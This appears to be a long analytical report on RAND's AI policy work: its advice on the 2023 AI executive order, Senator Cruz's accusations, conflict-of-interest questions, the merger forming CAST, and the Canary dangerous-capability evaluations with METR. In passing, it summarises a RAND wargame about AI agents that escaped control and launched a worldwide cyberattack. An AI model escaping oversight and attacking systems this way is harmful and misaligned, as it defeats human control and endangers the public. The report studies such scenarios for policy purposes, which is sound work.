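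There is little public evidence of staff unease about effective altruism. The best comes from Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, who told VentureBeat in January 2024 that neither effective altruism nor its rival, effective accelerationism, whose supporters want AI to advance as fast as possible, was "particularly helpful". He thought both were a small group's assumptions about the world and distracted people from existing problems.

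Posard did not accuse the center of pushing the movement's ideas. He invited anyone to try to push an ideological agenda at RAND, "because it is not set up to do that". His defense of the institution carries some weight because he also publicly criticized its president's intellectual circle. But one researcher's view is not proof, and staff with stronger objections had good reasons not to give their names to a reporter.

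RAND does not seem to have published a direct reply to its own staff. Management has answered in general terms, saying that evidence and data alone guide RAND's research and that it does not advocate for specific policies. The claim about advocacy is hard to reconcile with Alstott's list of proposals to the Senate, unless RAND does not count a researcher's recommendations as advocacy. Letting five experts disagree in its main newsletter was probably more reassuring than a statement would have been.

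### Absorbed, or running alongside

RAND may have absorbed the center, which learned to work like the rest of the organization. Or the center may have used RAND's name and reviewers while operating alongside the older divisions. Outsiders can most easily check authorship, methods and clients, but these don't all support the same interpretation.

The center's methods made it easier for RAND to absorb. Delphi panels, invented scenarios and plans in a military format were all familiar there, and the center applied them to AI instead of bringing in its own methods. Its leaders also presented their subject in the language of defense strategy. Alstott, Jim Mitre and two other RAND researchers gave a joint talk at Harvard, which the Berkman Klein Center announced as *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. Someone from the Pentagon would have found that title easier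 to take seriously than one about human extinction.

Engineers and political scientists from the older RAND led the biological study, with help from a fellow, while the new division and an outside company produced the report on weights. The biological study began before the new division was fully in place. If later reports mostly resemble the one on weights, the center has grown more separate from the rest of RAND.

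Neither study had a client, and in this respect the center clearly operated alongside the rest of RAND. Matheny had told Schneider that highly innovative groups often sit within larger organizations and use their infrastructure, citing CSET's place inside Georgetown as an example. By that standard, a center with its own research questions and money but RAND's reviewers and working methods was close to what he wanted.

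Review is the link that has lasted best. In a later report from the successor center, RAND again thanks Vermeer for reviewing the draft, this time along with Michael Sulmeyer. Two reports are too few to settle this, but twenty would probably be enough, and anyone can check new reports because the acknowledgments name the reviewers.

As chief research officer, Mitre now has to uphold RAND's standards for quality and independence across its research in the United States, including the division he used to run. His promotion suggests that the older parts of RAND trust the people who built the new division. It also gives RAND a good reason to have someone else rule on disputes about that division's donors or findings.

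## Advising the White House and answering the Senate

RAND's reviewers read its reports, but much of a policy center's advice never becomes a report. In 2023 RAND's leaders testified to Congress about AI and advised the White House as it prepared a large executive order on the subject. A year later Senator Ted Cruz accused RAND of an outsized role in writing that order. Drafts of the order are not public, but the testimony, the final order and Cruz's letter are, so anyone can check much of what he alleged.

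### From testimony to executive order

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) gave the Senate's homeland security committee eight recommendations on 8 March 2023. He thought the usual tools of national security were poorly suited to AI. Private companies were developing it faster than agencies could reorganize, and most of the people able to assess it had rarely worked on security. AI projects also produce few of the signals that intelligence agencies use to tell harmful projects from harmless ones.

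Most of his proposals were general. He asked the government to consider creating a regulatory framework for AI and tracking where the most powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He also wanted more money for biosecurity, and he wanted agencies to bring in private AI experts through short-term and part-time federal appointments.

Alstott spoke to a subcommittee of the same committee on 19 September, and by then some of these ideas included specific numbers. A company making a model gathers thousands of advanced chips, trains the model on them, and then either sells access over the internet or publishes the whole model, after which nobody can stop it from spreading. Alstott wanted oversight at each of these stages. Two of his six proposals dealt with gene synthesis instead, because he expected AI to make biological attacks easier while the machines that print DNA were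 getting cheaper.

His three-page written statement built on Matheny's testimony to Congress. According to a footnote, RAND testimony "is not a research publication", although witnesses routinely draw on RAND's research, so RAND's promise of peer review did not cover the proposals.

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 41 days after Alstott spoke. The official text, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), is 36 pages long and covers safety and security in Section 4. That December, press reports said RAND staff had supplied drafts for parts of the order. Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

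### Alstott's six recommendations and Section 4

Cruz wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations. The table sets each one beside the closest text in Section 4.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of very large computing clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) must report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Owners must report each cluster's existence, location and computing power. The Commerce Department must propose rules that make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. No security requirement for clusters and no checks on American customers | Partial |
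| 2. Developers of powerful AI, possibly models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, must protect them from theft and leaks | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations must report how they protect the training process and the weights. No minimum level of protection | Partial, with the same threshold |
| 3. Independent assessors must examine frontier models before training, during it and before release, and regulators could hold back unsafe ones | Developers must report the results of their own tests for dangerous abilities. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) must write testing guidelines. No independent assessment and no power to stop a release | Weak |
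| 4. Companies and agencies need a legal safe harbor for sharing safety and security problems | Nothing comparable | None |
| 5. Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines must know who their customers are | The White House science office must write a framework that encourages sellers to screen orders and customers. Agencies that fund life science must make researchers buy from sellers that follow it | Close, but weaker |
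| 6. Sellers must screen genetic material above a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for danger | The same framework, with technical standards and stress tests of the screening. No minimum length | Close, but weaker |

Five of the six recommendations have a counterpart in Section 4, and each time the order was weaker than what Alstott had asked for. Cruz cited the order as a whole, so a safe harbor could in principle be in another section, but he thought RAND had been most influential in Section 4. It would be fair to say that the order covered most of the subjects in a milder form, but "all six" is an overstatement.

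The third row has the largest gap. Alstott wanted somebody other than the developer to decide whether a model was safe enough to release, but under the order, the developer ran its own tests and sent in the results. Until NIST had written its guidelines, a company had to report tests on four dangers only if it had run them. The dangers were biological weapons, software attacks, influence over real or virtual events, and models that copy themselves.

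The cluster thresholds in the first row also differ in size. Alstott suggested a threshold of 10,000 advanced chips, while the order set one at a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time, can do roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the order's threshold was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, five times Alstott's figure. A cluster at that threshold would need more than 11 days at its theoretical maximum speed to reach 10²⁶ operations.

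Legal limits on presidential power probably explain much of the weakness. Alstott was addressing senators, who can pass new laws, while a president has to rely on existing ones. Biden based the reporting rules on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president some authority over industry for national defense. For gene synthesis, the order used federal research money instead, requiring laboratories that wanted grants to buy from sellers that screened their orders. The gaps in the table are therefore poor evidence that RAND lacked influence, because even an official who agreed with all of Alstott's proposals could not have put them all into an order.

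### What the matches can and cannot prove

The strongest sign of shared advice is the number 10²⁶, which Alstott proposed for frontier models six weeks before it appeared in the order as the threshold for reporting. But Alstott described it as several times larger than any system built so far, and anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models could well have chosen it too. In the order it was also a placeholder, which the Commerce Department could replace.

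The testimony is unlikely to have been the source, because a 36-page order that gives deadlines to many agencies was surely well advanced by 19 September. If RAND's advice reached the drafters, it probably did so earlier and in private, and Alstott was telling the Senate what RAND had already told the White House. The White House could also have influenced RAND's advice, since Alstott had worked there and may have known what officials were considering.

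The order's wording gives little evidence that anyone copied the testimony. Alstott wrote "frontier models" and "gene synthesis", where the order uses "dual-use foundation models" and "synthetic nucleic acids". But government lawyers would have changed the vocabulary of any outside draft, so the different terms don't rule one out. The order also contains ideas missing from Alstott's list. For example, its threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower than the general one. Other advisers may have suggested this threshold, or RAND may have done so privately.

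On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register 2026). It calls for a voluntary framework under which developers could let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before giving them to other trusted partners. This is closer to Alstott's third recommendation than anything in Biden's Section 4, but the resemblance is no reason to think he wrote it. RAND was one of many sources of ideas about frontier AI, and a statement from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) called the new order a rehash of the 2023 order, bipartisan bills and three years of intelligence legislation.

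Settling who wrote the 2023 text would require dated drafts, the messages sent with them, or an account from someone who was present when it was written.

### Cruz's charges and RAND's reply

Cruz's main complaints were that RAND had been too deeply involved in the order, was too close to the AI companies that would benefit, and had earlier helped the Biden administration censor Americans on social media.

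In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Cruz wrote that Matheny had openly acknowledged, days before the AI executive order was signed, that RAND was helping the White House with it. Cruz also cited later press reports that RAND's senior information scientist, which was Alstott's title, and other staff had provided "substantial" written drafts, especially for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play it down.

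These accounts are easier to reconcile than Cruz suggested. Recommendations can take the form of draft paragraphs, and a substantial first draft is still only initial if officials rewrite it. The disagreement is about how much of RAND's text officials kept. RAND could have helped its case by publishing what it sent. If the White House wanted its drafts kept private, RAND would have had to respect that, but it could still have named the provisions it worked on.

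Cruz's second complaint was that the order would discourage innovation and protect powerful, established companies. The reporting threshold was higher than any model had yet reached, so the first companies to bear the cost would have been the richest developers, including the two he named, Anthropic and OpenAI. The rules could still have favored them later, because a large company can afford the paperwork more easily than a small rival that grows past the threshold. His forecast is plausible, but it isn't evidence that anyone at RAND gave its advice in order to protect established companies.

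Cruz was also careless about the money, calling Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies when its funds come mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He could have cited a real connection instead, since Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Cruz also noted that Matheny sat on the board of the Horizon Institute, the fellowship nonprofit, which he took from Horizon's website on the day he wrote. This is probably the most useful fact in the letter for judging RAND's independence, because it connects RAND's president to a second route by which people reach the agencies that carry out AI policy.

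The third complaint had almost nothing to do with TASP, the new, donor-funded center where the dispute began. Cruz cited two Homeland Security contracts on misinformation, awarded in September 2021 and June 2022, both before Matheny took office. RAND's homeland security center held that work. Cruz asked for every federal grant or contract since January 2021 that related to misinformation or AI. He also asked for the names of everyone at RAND who had advised on the order and of new hires who had come from government.

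Cruz also objected to Helmus and Chandra's paper on AI and disinformation, which he read as RAND shifting its research to support the order. They had warned that a new president could overturn the order, as later happened, and suggested that Congress consider more permanent laws. There is no evidence that Helmus or Chandra had worked on the order, but readers would have wanted to know that other RAND staff had.

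Cruz gave RAND two weeks to reply. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists five requests in his letter, including one for a list of meetings. Neither RAND nor the committee seems to have published an answer, though RAND may have replied privately. Cruz's party was then in the minority in the Senate, so he could not easily force RAND to hand over documents. A detailed public answer would also have been risky for RAND, which works for both parties, because the letter came less than two months before a presidential election and was at least as much about Vice President Harris as about RAND.

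Staying silent also had a disadvantage. The spokesperson's brief description is still RAND's fullest known account of its part in the order, and readers have it mainly from RAND's critics.

### Matheny's seat on the Anthropic trust

Cruz told Matheny that "you are one of five members" of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but this was about nine months out of date. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* lists only three trustees, not including Matheny. A fuller version of the page appears in a comment under Zach Stein-Perlman's 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. According to Anthropic, Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to preempt potential conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Stein-Perlman knew this by 31 May 2024, more than three months before Cruz wrote.

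It was an easy mistake. Cruz's footnote cites Anthropic's announcement of the trust, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which still names Matheny as one of the first five trustees. A long TIME article in May 2024 also named him, and it reported another trustee's resignation but not his. Anthropic did little to publicize his departure, and Stein-Perlman complained that it should have done more.

Because of the error, RAND's critics missed their strongest argument. Matheny was a trustee of a frontier AI company while RAND was advising the White House on rules for such companies. Cruz's own footnote dates the announcement to 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified. Biden signed the order on 30 October, and Matheny remained a trustee until December.

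The seriousness of the conflict depends on what a trustee does. Anthropic designed the trust so that its members would have no financial interest in the company and would gradually gain the power to elect most of its board. Their duty was to make sure the company balanced its stockholders' interests against the public's. Matheny therefore had no shares that would gain value if the order helped Anthropic. He also held little power during his short time there, because the trust did not elect its first director, Jay Kreps, until May 2024.

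A trustee has a duty to the company's purpose and receives notice of major changes to its business. Some people who share Anthropic's view of AI risk would see no conflict between that duty and giving the government honest advice, but someone who thinks the company exaggerates the risk would see an adviser with ties to one side. RAND aims to avoid even apparent conflicts, and in explaining his departure, Anthropic effectively accepted that his position could at least look like one. Leaving before RAND began advising on the order would have been much better than leaving afterwards.

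McCauley's seat on OpenAI's board raised a similar question, but nothing in the letter connects her to the order.

### An earlier hire at the White House

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner extended the same suspicion to Matheny's time in the White House, where he worked from March 2021 to June 2022. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, which show that Matheny hired Benjamin Buchanan to help the administration with its AI policy. Buchanan was a senior researcher at CSET, Matheny's former think tank.

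Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks while their employers typically keep paying them. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. This weakens one criticism of such arrangements, that donors end up paying federal officials' wages.

The rest of the case is about personal and financial connections. According to the newspaper, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021, around the time both men entered government. Buchanan became one of the main designers of the limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic urged the Trump administration in 2025 to keep them. But the company was defending a policy that already existed, so its support is little evidence of why Buchanan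 had wanted the limits in 2022. A security official also had plenty of reasons to favor them that had nothing to do with any company.

The Washington Examiner cautioned that ties to CSET did not mean the think tank or its donors had dictated anyone's opinions. It said donors often support people who already agree with them, although this may still give wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules, answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and used an authority that Biden and Trump had both used to hire AI experts. The newspaper asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but printed none.

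This shows that Matheny had used the kind of appointment he recommended to the Senate in March 2023. It is not evidence about TASP, which did not exist yet, and the article ties Buchanan to chip exports rather than to the 2023 order. Cruz had criticized the practice in 2024 in a separate letter to federal agencies, published by the Senate Commerce Committee. He explained in the letter that agencies relied on it because carrying out everything in Biden's order would have required them to hire, pause other projects, give existing staff more work or borrow people from outside.

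### Choices for an institute that officials ask for help

Officials who are short of expertise will go on asking institutes like RAND for help, and an institute has several ways to respond.

Public testimony is the easiest form of advice to defend, because everyone can read it and both parties hear it at the same time. But it is a slow way to influence an order that officials are already writing, and it puts RAND's name on claims that its reviewers have not checked. Publishing advice also makes it easier to criticize. Cruz could compare Alstott's six points with the order only because Alstott had published them, and he could not quote the advice RAND gave in private.

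An institute can also limit itself to technical comments. An official might ask whether a threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would catch any existing cluster, or whether a gene synthesis company could screen fragments of 50 base pairs. Researchers can answer such questions from what they know best and leave the policy to the officials. But technical comments can also affect policy. A threshold determines who has to obey a rule, so a comment on the number can matter more than a page of draft text, and the institute may be blamed for a policy it was only asked to check.

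Officials can make this kind of advice public from the start. The order told the Commerce Department to hold a public consultation on models whose weights anyone can download, and to report to the president within 270 days. Anyone could contribute, including RAND's critics. This is the better route when a question can wait nine months, but officials often need an answer sooner.

Draft text is the most useful thing an institute can offer an overworked official, and the most risky for the institute. Officials may adopt a good paragraph almost unchanged, which makes the institute, in some sense, an author of the policy. RAND depends on contracts from whichever party is in power, so being seen as the author of one president's order is a serious problem when the next president revokes it on his first day. RAND could reduce the risk by offering two or three versions of a provision, from weak to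 strong, with their likely effects, and by offering the same help to members of Congress from both parties.

The fourth option is to lend the government a researcher, who works under government ethics rules and answers to officials. This makes responsibility clearer than when an outsider emails a draft. But the public may learn about the arrangement only years later, as it did with Buchanan, and the institute's donors will appear to have benefited whether or not they did.

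Disclosure matters for all of these, but RAND's usual promise is to disclose who paid for its published research, which does not include a draft sent to the White House. RAND has not said whether gifts or a government contract paid for its help with the order. If gifts did, a foundation was in effect subsidizing the writing of federal policy, which is Cruz's main complaint. If it was a contract, the government was paying RAND for advice, as it has since the 1940s.

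When an institute agrees to help, it could settle this by asking the officials for permission to announce, on the day they publish the policy, which provisions it worked on, whether it supplied text, who paid for the work, and which of its leaders held posts with affected companies. It would not need to release the drafts. Some officials would refuse, and some would ask a less open institute for help instead. Opponents would certainly use the list. But publishing it would have answered the first of Cruz's questions, and much of the second, nearly a year before he asked them.

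## Merging the center into a successor

On 1 October 2025, about eight months after the end of the executive order that RAND had helped with, RAND merged TASP with the Meselson Center to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST). Sella Nevo, who had run the Meselson Center, became CAST's founding director. RAND wrote in its November newsletter that the two centers were "joining forces", and it put their reports on a single web page.

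### Why RAND merged them

The only reason RAND gave was that CAST would combine "world-class policy analysis" with "leading technical expertise". That explains little, because TASP already employed both policy analysts and people who understood chips.

Overlap between the centers is a better explanation. In 2025 RAND advertised for someone to lead the Meselson Center's work on AI security policy. The new hire would deal with the White House, regulators, the intelligence agencies and foreign governments, and would represent RAND at congressional hearings. That year TASP was also recruiting for a team that advised American and European officials on AI policy. A White House official could easily have heard from both centers about the same problem. After the merger RAND advertised the Meselson post again, this time at CAST, with much the same duties.

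The centers had also divided the work on biology awkwardly. TASP was hiring people to write tests of whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon, while RAND had a separate center that specialized in biological threats.

Money is harder to assess. On 21 October, three weeks after the merger, RAND laid off staff around the world. *RAND Lays Off Local Workers* (Casuso, 2025) put the total at 192, including 73 at the Santa Monica headquarters. Briefly's *California-based RAND Corp. cuts 11% of its workforce*, a digest of a Los Angeles Daily News story, cites tax filings in which RAND reported 2,211 employees for 2021 and 2,396 for 2023. The increase of 185 is close to the 192 jobs cut, which fits RAND's statement that it was "returning to staffing levels of a few years ago". The 11% in the headline doesn't match the filings, since 192 is 8% of 2,396, but the filings may count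 everyone who worked for RAND at some point in the year.

RAND's spokesman did not explain the cuts, and no published source connects them to the merger. CAST relied mainly on donors, so a shortage of federal work would have hurt the older divisions first. By 2026, RAND was hiring for CAST again. Its advertisement *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for CAST (Term)* was for someone to handle the center's purchasing and budgets and keep its research projects on schedule. The merger may have saved a director's salary and some administrative costs, a small amount for an organization with revenue of $470 million.

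Open Philanthropy's May 2025 gift was less than a quarter the size of its October 2023 gift for the same uses, which is one hint that the centers' own money was getting tighter. But other donors had come in by then, so the center's total income may not have fallen.

### What CAST kept, added and gave up

RAND lists eight research areas for CAST but described TASP's subject in one sentence, so the middle column below relies on the two centers' job advertisements and reports.

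| Subject | Before the merger | At CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | TASP | Kept |
| Technology policy and governance | TASP | Kept |
| AI and energy | TASP, as one of many topics for residents | Kept, as an area of its own |
| AI and biology | Both centers | Kept, with the testing program Canary |
| AI security | Mainly the Meselson Center | Kept |
| Bioresilience, meaning how well a society withstands an outbreak | Meselson Center | Kept |
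| Mirror biology | Neither center named it | Probably added |
| AI analysts | Neither center | Added |
| How artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect relations between states | TASP | Now in a separate center |

Mirror biology concerns possible organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. RAND warns that such organisms could endanger people, animals and plants everywhere. The subject suits a donor-supported center because nobody has made a mirror organism yet, so few agencies have a reason to commission a study.

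The largest loss was the work on AGI, which had occupied one of the two main teams TASP was recruiting for in July 2025. Three weeks after the merger, Joel Predd and colleagues still described this work as an "initiative". Their report covered four sessions of an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped control. Michael Vermeer, a skeptic about forecasts of human extinction, was one of its four authors. By 12 March 2026 RAND was listing a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which Predd directs, beside CAST, so it had closed two centers and opened two.

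American competitiveness is also less prominent at CAST than it was at TASP, since none of CAST's eight areas mentions competition between countries. In the autumn of 2026, though, CAST's page, RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology*, still featured a paper on American strategy for superintelligence and a comparison of how well China and the United States can spread new technology.

### Four studies from the newsletter

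RAND filled the merger newsletter with recent studies from both centers but did not say which center had produced each one. It chose the studies itself, so they are a sample of the work it was proudest of.

The first was an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists by Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak on whether AI could cause a major war. They considered six ways it could. AI could give a state such an advantage that its leaders saw an opportunity to attack, or lead a rival to attack first to prevent the state from gaining that advantage. It could lead states to expect smaller losses from aggression. It could cause so much upheaval at home that leaders looked for an enemy abroad. Military systems could act by accident, and software could give leaders wrong or overly aggressive advice.

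Burdette and colleagues thought none of these routes was likely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises, nuclear weapons deter attacks, and institutions and human oversight also help prevent war. The argument is strongest for the first four routes, which resemble older fears about new weapons and economic shocks. It is weaker for accidents and bad advice, since both could undermine human oversight. Mitre signed this fairly reassuring conclusion while running the Global and Emerging Risks division (GER), even though many of its donors give because they fear a catastrophe.

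The second study was about electricity for data centers. Ismael Arciniegas Rueda and six colleagues reviewed the literature, talked to experts and found 66 barriers to expanding the capacity of the American grid. They grouped the barriers under slow permits, expensive and inefficient procedures for connecting to the grid, underused transmission lines and too few supplementary sources of power. They estimated that their proposals could free 92 to 297 gigawatts by 2030, with one gigawatt being about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

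The top of that range is more than three times the bottom, and even the bottom would require regulators, planners and grid operators to adopt the proposals. The range is too wide to use for grid planning, but the list of barriers is useful without it. This study is the most like ordinary RAND work of the four, because each proposal is addressed to officials or companies who could carry it out.

For the third, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built an index of specialized AI tools for biology, such as those that design proteins. The team started with more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and selected 57 that represented the most advanced capabilities. It judged each one by its capabilities, potential for misuse, accessibility and maturity. It rated 13 as "red", the highest priority for action, and 15 as "amber", for case-by-case review.

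The 13 are almost a quarter of the tools analyzed but only about 1 percent of those the team started with. Many of the riskiest tools are open source, so their developers cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded, which makes the problem harder to manage than it looks. An index like this also goes out of date quickly, so RAND is developing a platform, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, that will assess new tools continuously and partly automatically.

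The last study was about how Americans could protect themselves physically from a new disease before a vaccine was available. The team compared a pathogen that spreads fast, one that spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and one that persists and multiplies in the environment. For the first two, they recommended larger stockpiles of respirators and air cleaners, plus a detection system that does not need to know which pathogen it is looking for. For the third, they mostly recommended more research. The subject was typical of the Meselson Center and has little to do with AI.

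### Canary

Canary is a joint program with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. RAND mainly studies whether people could misuse a model, while METR studies what models can do on their own. The Audacious Project's *Canary* (2024) set the goal that by 2027 any new AI system could go through rigorous safety tests before release. In RAND's *Canary*, Matheny called the program the first RAND project to assess frontier systems "while still in development".

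The Audacious Project is a group of donors based at TED, the conference organization. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the group raised about $38 million for Canary, including about $17 million for METR. If RAND received the rest, its share of about $21 million was larger than any single gift it is known to have received from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for this kind of work. Some of the donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, were new to the center. Coefficient Giving and Jaan Tallinn also contributed, so Canary made the center less dependent on its old donors without replacing them.

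RAND's main published result from this money is a 2026 study of AI agents, which are language models that can browse the web and run software. Biological tools normally require expertise, so an agent that could operate them would lower that barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in two ways. They first asked the models which tool suited a task. Many models scored at or near 80 percent on plain questions about what tools do, but all seven did worse when the question described a realistic project.

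They then had the agents run two tools on simple tasks, one tool for predicting how viral proteins might evade immunity and one for designing proteins. The agents often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandling data. More biological detail in the instructions did not reliably help. The leading commercial models also refused many requests, especially those involving a virus. Lee and colleagues checked that refusals did not explain the lower scores on realistic questions, a problem that RAND's 2023 chatbot experiment had largely left unresolved.

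The study is good evidence that agents make the tools easier to use. Because it covers only the first steps of using them, it is weak evidence about whether a beginner could make anything dangerous. Its funding statement is much better than the center's early ones because it names seven donors, while the report on protecting AI models thanked "RAND supporters". The peer review was not fully independent, because one of the two reviewers, Sana Zakaria, had helped write the index of biological tools that the study builds on.

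Nevo was more worried by July 2026. He told RAND that models could now work with cloud laboratories, which run experiments ordered remotely, and could design and make "potentially concerning products" without human help. He said RAND's evaluations showed models getting closer to synthesizing pathogens on their own, but he gave no figures. A month later Steph Guerra, who leads CAST's work on AI and biology, told Axios that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She was discussing a RAND report that proposed nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). The measures would restrict dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early and deter attackers. Both statements can be true, but an official deciding how urgently to act would want to know which thresholds remain.

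The most direct test of how much chatbots help beginners came from outside Canary. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly gave 153 novices either a language model or only the internet for eight weeks of laboratory work. METR (2026) published reflections by one of the people behind the trial. One model of that period had beaten 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet the trial found no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed a core set of tasks. A model's test score can therefore be a poor guide to what a beginner will manage at a laboratory bench with its help. The trial is less reassuring about the systems Nevo described, because an agent that orders work from a cloud laboratory needs no beginner at the bench.

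METR's latest results concern abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at this work and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

If models keep improving quickly, a set of tests that takes a year to build may be too easy by the time it is ready, which is a serious problem for Canary's 2027 goal. METR's update covers publicly available models, so it is not evidence that every new system could be tested before release. Canary may have run pre-release tests privately for companies, but nobody outside can check progress toward the goal unless RAND and METR publish which models they examined and when.

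### AI systems that do the research

CAST also wants to build AI analysts that can do its own research "at machine speed and scale". RAND has published almost nothing else about this plan, and it has not said which studies the analysts would work on or what results they have had.

The rest of RAND uses AI more modestly. William Marcellino, a linguist who directs the development of its AI tools, described several in RAND's *What to Expect from AI in 2026* (2026). Some help design wargames or search thousands of RAND reports, and another compares the transcripts of 100 or 200 interviews to find patterns. He thought people would be necessary for a long time because models can be "both brilliant and stupid". *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports* (Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether models could be trusted with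 material like RAND's. The team included Edward Geist, whose main worry about AI two years earlier had been machine error.

AI analysts could do some of CAST's work well. Lee and colleagues already used a panel of language models to grade their agents, after checking the panel's verdicts. An AI analyst could also reread the literature on power grids every month. The report on protecting AI models would be much harder to automate, because its evidence came from 32 people who trusted the researchers enough to talk.

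Review is likely to limit how many reports CAST can publish. RAND used two outside or senior readers for each of the center's reports on AI security and biological tools, and it has few people who can judge such work. If CAST produced ten times as many drafts, it would have to find many more reviewers, read each draft less carefully or let AI do some of the checking. RAND's standards hold research teams responsible for their assumptions and methods, so a sensible first step would be to publish one AI-written study with a record of every error the human reviewers found.

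### The new leaders of 2026

RAND also changed the leadership above CAST. Mitre left GER on 12 January 2026 to become RAND's chief research officer, with authority over research priorities across its American divisions. Matan Chorev, his deputy and a former State Department official, took over GER on 12 March. On 26 May, RAND put Anu Narayanan in charge of the National Security Research Division, which she had run temporarily since February (RAND, 2026).

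Mitre would have been a plausible candidate for promotion even if GER had never existed. He had spent more than ten years at the Pentagon, where he was executive director of the 2018 National Defense Strategy, and he had already run a defense program at RAND. His promotion therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GER had become one of RAND's most respected divisions, though it did put the head of a division only about two years old above the heads of divisions with decades of history.

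His appointment may reflect Matheny's confidence in him more than the older divisions' views. Before her promotion, Narayanan had led or contributed to studies for the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security, and had held management posts in the Army's center and Project AIR FORCE. RAND gave its main Pentagon division to someone who had risen through the defense side, so the GER leadership was not taking over the organization. RAND's *Leadership* lists Chorev at the same rank as the heads of the other research divisions.

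GER's growth is better evidence of its standing. RAND now lists directors for several other centers and programs in the division, covering China, forecasting, American grand strategy and long-range policy. K. Jack Riley helped launch the grand strategy center while he led the National Security Research Division, so the center appears to have moved from there to GER. Nidhi Kalra, who directs the long-range policy center, ranked other dangers above AI in RAND's 2024 discussion. The division now includes people who disagree with CAST about what matters most. RAND has not published what share of its own money goes to GER, which would be a more reliable sign of the division's standing than any appointment.

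### One center or two

The merger gave RAND one director to decide which team takes a question and gave officials one place to call. This helps most where AI and biology overlap, because testing a model for biological risk requires both programmers and biologists. The merger also let the center's teams share administration. Of the eight leaders RAND names at CAST, three run operations and four run research on AI policy, AI security, the overlap of AI and biology, and biological risk.

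Those four have to cover eight research areas, and RAND names no separate head for compute, energy or the AI analysts. Compute had been one of TASP's best-known subjects. A small field can lose its place in a merged center when its best-known researcher leaves, and RAND's public pages would not make this obvious.

Keeping both centers would have protected disease work unrelated to AI. Interest in AI is growing so quickly that a joint director will always have a reason to make the next hire someone who works on AI models instead of respirators. Two centers could also have appealed to different donors, and a scandal at one would have done less damage to the other. A merger makes sense if the two staffs already need each other every week, as the people testing models for biological risk did, but much less sense if they share only a general concern about catastrophe.

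RAND could have kept both centers and divided the subjects more clearly, with AI in one and biology in the other. That would have been easy, but the tests of AI models for biological risk and the money for Canary would still have belonged partly to each. Putting the geopolitics of AGI in a separate center was a better division, because wargames about how states would react require different skills from laboratory evaluations. Some overlap remains, since CAST's remit includes the strategic effects of AI hacking and Predd's team has already run an exercise about a global cyberattack.
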